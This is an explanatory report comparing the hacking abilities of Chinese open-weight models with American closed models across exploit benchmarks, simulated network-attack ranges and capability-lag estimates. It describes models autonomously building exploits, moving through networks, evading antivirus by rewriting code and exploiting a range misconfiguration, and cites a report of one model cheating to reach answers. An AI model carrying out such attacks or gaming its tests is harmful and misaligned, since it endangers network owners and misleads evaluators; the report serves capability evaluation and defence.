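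UK AISI's results were similar. When it ran its full set of 96 exercises with 50 million tokens each, instead of 70 exercises with 2.5 million, each Chinese model still matched the same closed models as before. Testing at a single token budget may therefore be enough to rank models, provided they all get the same budget, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. At the prices UK AISI used, 50 million tokens of GLM-5.2 cost roughly $23, which a criminal with a valuable target could easily afford.

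Comparing scores across evaluators is harder still, since they don't set limits in the same way. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens on CTF-Archive. It counted the model's output in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at a further 2%. UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is therefore not simply two and a half times CAISI's. Z.ai set no time limit when it ran CyberGym for its model card, *GLM-5.3*, which lists a score of 77.2% for GLM-5.2. SaferAI's score for the same model on the same benchmark was close to that at 50 million tokens, but about 40 percentage points lower at 2 million.

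### Building a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for counting a crash as a successful exploit, because the hardest work comes after the crash. It tracks a model's progress beyond that point, using 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is on billions of devices and has strong defences. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, even though they are publicly known.

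The model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley record its progress with 16 flags in five tiers, of which tier 1 is the most advanced:

| Tier | What the model has to demonstrate | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the flawed code | 2 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw | 3 |
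| 3 | It has limited control inside V8's own protective barrier | 4 |
| 2 | It can locate, read or change memory beyond that barrier | 5 |
| 1 | It controls what the program does next, or runs arbitrary code | 2 |

The scoring program runs every submission on clean copies of V8. For the higher tiers, it uses fresh random values each time, so a model can't score by claiming success or memorising an answer.

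Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 software flaws in May 2026. The eight publicly available models could usually reach and trigger a flaw. Among these, only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, and it did so on one flaw, using OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI reports ExploitBench scores as the share of available flags that a model captured. In July 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos Preview on the CTF-Archive puzzles, so a model that is better at puzzles evidently isn't always better at exploits.

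These percentages are easy to misread because every flag counts the same. A model that reached and triggered all 41 flaws but gained no control over any of them would capture 5 of the 16 flags for each flaw and score about 31%. GLM-5.2 scored lower than that.

In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI from July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than half of Mythos Preview's score. But it ran arbitrary code on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. The code-execution result would matter more to an attacker who needs to take over the target.

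GLM-5.2 also scored 24% in the joint test, about three points higher than CAISI had reported two weeks earlier, and the two institutes don't explain the change. The most likely explanation is that the joint test allowed more attempts at each task. Japan's AI Safety Institute later gave GLM-5.2 one attempt at each task and measured 21.0%, almost the same as CAISI's first figure. Z.ai's model card lists 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, almost the same as in the joint test, and Z.ai says it counts a flag if the model captured it in any of three attempts. CAISI took the best of three attempts when it tested GLM-5.3, and it may have done the same in the joint test.

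This is not proof, because Z.ai could have copied the two older models' scores from the institutes. If the explanation is right, the extra three points come from the scoring, and GLM-5.2 was no better than CAISI first measured.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge amount of text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability still grew faster than the company had expected.

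Z.ai published scores on three cyber benchmarks. One of them, ExploitGym, has several hundred tasks covering ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. A model passes a task only if it produces a working exploit. Z.ai used 869 of these tasks, with time limits of two and six hours.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
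| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 has the highest CyberGym score of the six, but it leads Fable 5 by only about ten of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 once on each task, so chance could easily explain that lead. Ranking first on CyberGym now means little, because all six models score within about seven points of each other and the benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models.

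GLM-5.3 still clearly trails the top models on exploit benchmarks. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score and beat Opus 4.8, but scored more than 20 points below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With six hours per task on ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than twice as many working exploits as GLM-5.3. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* similarly interprets the release as progress in a narrow set of abilities that does not put Z.ai ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI overall.

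GLM-5.3 matches the best models on CyberGym but is far behind them on exploits, partly because Z.ai's training was aimed at finding flaws. Crashes also suit this kind of training, because a program can check each attempt and immediately give the model the result.

The other part is that an exploit has many stages, and each depends on the one before. Suppose there are five stages and a model has an 80% chance of getting through each. It will then finish about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 90% per stage, it will finish 59% of the time. This is a rough picture, since real stages differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but it shows how two models that are nearly equal at single steps can differ widely in finished exploits. It also fits the change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, where the CyberGym score rose by 7 points and the ExploitBench score by 30.

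The ExploitGym results also depend on the time limit. GLM-5.3 led Opus 4.8 by 25 exploits after two hours but by only 10 after six. Kimi K3 nearly doubled its total with the extra time. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because the results then reflect the speed of the service running a model as well as the model's ability. Z.ai adjusted the times to each model's typical speed, which it put at 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much as Kimi K3 in the same two hours.

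### Independent tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September 2026, judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI scored it at about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞. The Japanese institute's score was 8.34 points (52%), but CAISI's is the best of three attempts and the Japanese institute's comes from a single attempt, so the real gap is probably smaller.

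Japan's institute got a very different result in its first run, in which GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test. Two controlled whether the model could still see its earlier reasoning, and the third was an explicit instruction to use its reasoning mode. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task and its score rose almost fourteenfold. GLM-5.2's score rose only to 3.37.

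The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which mattered. If it had published the first result, it would have reported that Z.ai's new model was worse at hacking than the old one. A low score is somewhat suspect if the evaluator has not read the logs, particularly when the model is newly released.

The tiers give a better idea of the change than the averages do:

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at tier 1 | Tasks at tier 3 or higher |
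|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

GLM-5.2 rarely got past triggering the flaw. GLM-5.3 gained at least some control on three quarters of the tasks and ran arbitrary code on seven of them. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task, and took just over 74 hours.

The institute warns that this does not show the model can break into browsers. It tested V8 on its own, without the further layers of protection in a real browser. The flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even finished exploits. However, attackers can choose their own tools and instructions, and may get better results from the model than the institute did. Exploits for known flaws are still useful to attackers, since many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix.

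On 29 September, Anthropic published the results of its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

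Results on ExploitBench are more mixed. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% overall in Z.ai's test and 57.2% in CAISI's, close to Mythos Preview's score. But Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws in Lee and Brumley's test, while GLM-5.3 did so on seven in Japan's. The evaluators used different settings and numbers of attempts, which may explain some of the difference. GLM-5.3 probably gets about as far as Mythos Preview did in most cases, but it is less clear whether it runs arbitrary code as often.

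Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for keeping such models under control, so it has an interest in this result. CAISI and Japan's institute have no such commercial stake, and both also found GLM-5.3 very capable. The age of Mythos Preview, which dates from April, is a more important limit on Anthropic's comparison. When GLM-5.3 came out, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already well ahead of it by Z.ai's own figures.

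The use of Mythos Preview outside benchmarks also gives some idea of what this level of skill makes possible. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anyone can now use GLM-5.3 for the same purpose, or to attack software that its owners have not yet fixed.

So far there is little public sign of such attacks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since Z.ai released the weights. Blanco reports that Lambert sees this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at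 all.

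## Can the models carry out a whole network attack on their own?

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one computer, but the files or accounts the attacker wants are often on another machine that outsiders can't reach directly. The attacker searches the first machine for passwords and connections, uses them to enter a second one, and repeats this until they reach the target. The best Chinese open-weight models can now complete attacks like this on small simulated networks without human help, but most of their attempts fail.

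Long attacks require skills that a single task does not. The model has to decide which machines are worth attacking and keep track of what it has found, since a password from an early step may become useful only much later. It also has to notice when an approach isn't working and try something else.

A whole network attack also takes many more steps than a single exploit, so small differences in reliability matter more. If an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and allows one try at each, a model with a 93% chance of completing each step will finish about one attack in ten, while a model with a 99% chance will finish about seven in ten.

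Evaluators measure these skills on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts an attack of many steps.

### The Last Ones

UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 computers on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model has access to the network from the start, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

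GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. On the short exercises, V4 Pro had matched the stronger Opus 4.5. The results on UK AISI's other ranges were broadly similar, but the institute treats all its range results as weaker evidence than the short exercises because it has far fewer ranges than exercises.

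Kimi K3 got further in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, reaching step 17 on average and completing the whole attack in one of its ten runs. That average includes the complete run, so the other nine must have averaged around step 15. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average with their system-level safeguards switched off. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the two most capable in six and seven of their ten runs.

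With one success in ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But that success shows that the model can finish such an attack. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

An attacker can also try more than once. If the true success rate were 10%, ten independent runs would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed runs might alert the defenders.

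### Multi-stage scenarios

The security firm Irregular has its own set of long attack scenarios, CyScenarioBench. They draw on real incidents, and the model has to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when something fails.

GLM-5.2 completed none of the full network attack scenarios when Irregular tested it in July 2026. It often finished the reconnaissance (finding out what is on the network) or an early break-in, but could not complete the remaining stages. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on these scenarios, although Irregular judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to be in a similar range to theirs.

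In October, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how, in these attacks, the model broke into one application and used it to reach internal services. The model also set up alternative connections through the network, coordinated work on several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed. It did not refuse any of the tasks.

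Z.ai's extra post-training was therefore enough to take the model from completing no scenarios to completing several. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is still far ahead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which came out of work with OpenAI, reports that the model completed nine of ten scenarios at least once. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap between three of 13 and nine of ten is probably too large to come only from the choice of scenarios.

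Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is also generous, because a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that always succeeds. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate across all attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27%.

A benchmark from Fudan University in Shanghai gives a more detailed comparison of several Chinese models. For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight networks with 156 internal hosts, of which 113 were decoys that played no part in the attack. They told each model only where to enter, and counted how many of the intended targets it took over. These are the average success rates over three attempts:

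| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.7% |

Three of the four Chinese models came close to Opus 4.7, but none reached half of GPT-5.5's score. The two-hour limit may have lowered some of their scores. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes and Kimi K2.6 averaged 104, so many of their runs probably ended because time ran out. GPT-5.5 averaged only 85 minutes. The figure for Opus 4.7 leaves out 12 attempts in which it refused to continue.

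### Better-defended networks

The Last Ones no longer separates the best models well, and UK AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, reports that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and is not Anthropic's most capable model.

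One of the new ranges, "Doing Life", is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that every machine has real-time antivirus software and that weaker login methods are disabled. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The one-run difference could easily be chance. Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

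AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot AI had tried to limit the model's hacking ability before releasing it. The model might have been even better at hacking without this step, but it can still break into a network with basic defences, and it refused none of UK AISI's tasks.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, but two closed OpenAI models did. UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, although it produced more than twice as many exploits as GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own six-hour test.

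Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed parts of the network, for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. They had to gain administrative control of the research part, and UK AISI told them nothing about how to do so. They ran experiments on the protected services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

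GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The 100-million-token budget used on The Last Ones would therefore have been enough for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. Its advantage over the open-weight models seems to come from greater ability rather than a much larger budget.

### What the ranges leave out

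The Last Ones differs from a well-run company network in several ways, and Zero Energy corrects only some of them:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the target | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on the machines |
| People or AI responding to an intrusion | None | None |

The planted route guarantees that a solution exists, so a model that keeps trying on The Last Ones will eventually look in the right place. An intruder on a real network, however, may spend days on machines that lead nowhere. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows that the best closed models no longer need this guarantee.

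But Zero Energy was also easier to attack than UK AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work properly in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services, real users or old systems that most organisations have. Some of these would make an attack harder, but old systems and careless users often make it easier.

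The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation, since a model on an undefended range doesn't need to avoid detection. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On networks of six and 30 hosts, the attacker captured every target when there were no defenders and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated military network, it went from taking over all 16 hosts to taking over none.

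Defenders did not always help this much. On a simulated company network, the strongest defending model cut the number of compromised hosts by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster but lost 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender. It had failed to change the stolen passwords and had locked itself out of the system.

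Current models would probably give an alert defender plenty to notice. In the Fudan tests, the models repeatedly set off honeypots, fake services meant to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. But Liu, Dai and colleagues also observed that when antivirus software deleted the models' malicious code, the models rewrote it and regained access.

Even the best closed models have improved less at avoiding detection than at attacking. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at the same suite's simulated network attacks.

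A success rate from an undefended range therefore probably overstates what a model could do against a company with a good security team. It may be a fair guide to what it could do against the many small organisations that have nobody watching their networks.

### Weak hacking or weak planning?

The number of steps a model completes doesn't show why it stopped partway through an attack. It may lack the technical skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but lose track of its plan, overlook a password it has already found, or keep repeating a method that doesn't work. UK AISI says its results on The Last Ones can't distinguish between these explanations.

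Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's main weakness was in sustaining long chains of dependent steps. The model was good at reverse engineering, cryptography and building custom exploits, and in many of the challenges it failed, it still ran code or entered an internal network.

The same problem appeared in the Fudan tests. Several models broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically, so they missed the login details for the company's code store. The code there would have led them to a flaw in another application. They also spent many steps attacking hosts that had no weakness, where an experienced human tester would have moved on.

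Liu, Dai and colleagues also gave the models hints, which helps to separate the two explanations. A map of the network and details of its weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. Finding the right place to attack was evidently part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks even with these hints. Those failures could come from poor execution or a lack of technical skill.

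Technical skill probably matters more on a range like Zero Energy, where the models had to invent new techniques to get past protected services, so a model that organised its work perfectly could still fail there.

Why a model stalls matters, because a skilled criminal can supply the planning that the model lacks. The person could point out the overlooked password or tell the model to abandon a dead end, and leave the technical work to the model. Zorz reports that UK AISI expects human guidance to improve results like those on Zero Energy, but that it did not measure by how much. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on its own, and someone who knows how to attack a network could probably get further with it.

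## How far behind Western models are they, and how is the gap calculated?

Most estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American closed models. This capability lag is the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of the closed model whose scores it matches. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

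Some defenders had access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable, on 14 August. Axios reported that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two more weeks, so those defenders had a head start of between four and five months.

### CAISI's method: item response theory

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring. Students' marks on different exams are hard to compare because one exam may be harder than another, so the method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

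Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as the ability climbs above the difficulty and falls towards zero as the ability drops below it.

CAISI starts with a grid showing how each model did on each task. It then adjusts its estimates of each model's ability and each task's difficulty until the predicted probabilities fit the grid as well as possible. A task that nearly every model fails gets a high difficulty. A model that solves half of a hard set gets a higher ability than one that solves half of an easy set, so the models don't all have to attempt the same tasks. CAISI fitted 15 benchmarks and 35 models at once for its overall comparison of GLM-5.2 with other models.

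CAISI reports the abilities in points, on a scale where 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. A lead of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is:

| Success rate of the weaker model | With 200 more points | With 400 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

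A lead of 400 points is therefore obvious on hard tasks and almost invisible on easy ones.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

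The formula contains no dates, so to get a lag in months, CAISI plots the abilities of each country's frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to them. A frontier model here is one that beats every earlier model from the same country. V4 Pro was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older, and CAISI's chart shows American models leading Chinese ones by roughly the same length of time.

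Random error in the scores has little effect on this result. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, American models gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or roughly 54 points a month, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

A more serious weakness is that the method describes each model with a single number. CAISI's overall score for V4 Pro gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so strong scores in other areas could offset a weak one in cyber. CAISI also fits a separate scale to the cyber results alone, and the two scales can give different lags. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, but similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of about four months.

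### UK AISI's method: finding a match

UK AISI uses a simpler method. It runs open and closed models on the same tests, finds the earlier closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short hacking exercises, a lag of four months. On the simulated network The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. The institute's estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results.

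Matching is easy to follow, needs no statistical model, and keeps the two kinds of test apart. But an open-weight model often falls between two closed ones, and the lag then depends on which one the evaluator picks. UK AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to Opus 4.5 on the short exercises and reported a lag of five months. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads the same chart as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months.

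V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside the range of 4 to 7 months. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models, so it must have been more than seven months behind the closed frontier. UK AISI gives its network results less weight, but the headline range still fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro.

### The published estimates

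Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into an index of overall ability, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. Both figures cover open-weight models from any country.

Epoch AI also has an index for cyber ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on this index, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The estimate dates from November 2026 or earlier.

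Officials of China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind its leading American rivals, according to *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). The estimate is known only through the diplomat, who spoke anonymously, and the regulator did not respond to questions, so it is unclear what the officials were comparing.

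Some evaluators name a similar closed model without giving a lag. In those cases, the table shows the time between the two models' releases, marked with an asterisk.

| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best at each time | Overall | 3 on average |
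| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6* |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4* |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Irregular, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 6* |
| SaferAI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber and biology | "A few" |
| Chinese officials, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not stated | 3 to 6 |
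| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | 4* |
| Barry, by November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Network attacks | 4* |

CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular used different tests, and all found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on at least some hacking tasks. This makes GLM-5.2's cyber lag the best supported figure in the table. No estimate covers chemical or nuclear weapons, manipulation or loss of control. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

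### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

DeepSeek's own results make V4 Pro look much closer to the frontier than CAISI's do. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. CAISI agrees with DeepSeek about some of the benchmarks. It repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond and got the same result. The difference comes mainly from which tests each of them counted:

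| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics but was well behind on the last two tests. CAISI does not publish PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish this set of puzzles. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, so these results are better evidence of general ability than results on public tests.

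V4 Pro was also well behind on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public, so secrecy does not explain everything. DeepSeek did not include those puzzles in its report. A company that chooses which benchmark results to publish will prefer those on which its model does well, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

The easier benchmarks also measure the gap poorly. When both models score above 90%, even a large difference in ability separates their scores by only a few percentage points. Mathematics counts for a fifth of CAISI's overall score, but most of the measured difference between V4 Pro and American models comes from the harder tests.

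CAISI's figure of eight months is therefore more credible than the two months implied by DeepSeek's data. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. UK AISI's results give CAISI's estimate some independent support, since they also put V4 Pro further behind than DeepSeek's figures do.

### Few tests, and few models to compare

Other disagreements come from limited data. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber ability using only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while estimates for other models were based on several benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error and did not publish a lag in months. Testing only on ExploitBench would underestimate a model that is better at other kinds of hacking than at building exploits.

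GLM-5.3's estimated lag varies widely by test. On CyberGym, it narrowly beat the closed models in Z.ai's comparison, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so matching models on that test alone would give no lag. On ExploitBench, it was close to Mythos Preview, which was four months older. On Irregular's attack scenarios, it made the kind of progress that closed models first made with GPT-5.2, eight months earlier. Barry's estimate of six to seven months falls within this range.

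Even a broad index can be quite imprecise. Epoch AI gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 in May 2026, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval contains the scores of both GPT-5, which came out eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after it. The errors in different models' scores are probably partly correlated, so the order of the models is more certain than these intervals suggest. But a difference of one or two months between two estimates of the gap may mean very little.

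### Is the comparison fair to both sides?

In the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations, the American models ran without the system-level safeguards that are always on for the public. With those safeguards, they would have refused some tasks and scored lower, so the gap would have looked smaller.

Switching off the filters makes sense for comparing ability, but it is less useful for working out what a criminal gains from a Chinese model. A criminal without special access has to choose between a filtered American model and an unfiltered Chinese one, and for some attacks the Chinese model may already be the better tool.

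CAISI left the refusal training in place in all the models, although an attacker could remove it from GLM-5.2. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' capabilities. Both choices may make the Chinese models look slightly further behind than they would be in the hands of a determined attacker.

Using release dates introduces a different bias, because the lag counts only announced models, and a laboratory may use a stronger one internally for months before announcing it. The gap between Chinese open-weight models and the best existing American models is therefore probably larger than any figure in the table.

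### Cost

Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, but the size of the difference depends on which American model they are compared with. UK AISI compared them with the flagship models they matched. At advertised prices, a full run on one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its costs may have differed.

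V4 Pro's figure is so low largely because most of the tokens in a long agent run are repeated text, which DeepSeek bills at a much lower rate. At each step, an agent resends the whole history of the task, most of which the model has already processed. In May 2026, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input and $0.0145 per million for repeated text.

CAISI made the cost comparison harder for DeepSeek by excluding American models that were significantly weaker than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. For tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. An American user who needs only V4 Pro's level of ability can therefore get it from an American company at a similar price.

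Cost also affects what the lag means in practice. Evaluators usually give every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is limited by money. At UK AISI's prices, one run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, which would pay for about 71 runs with V4 Pro. If failed attempts have no consequences, many cheap attempts can make up for some lack of skill, but they won't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

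### Does training on Western models' outputs explain the gap?

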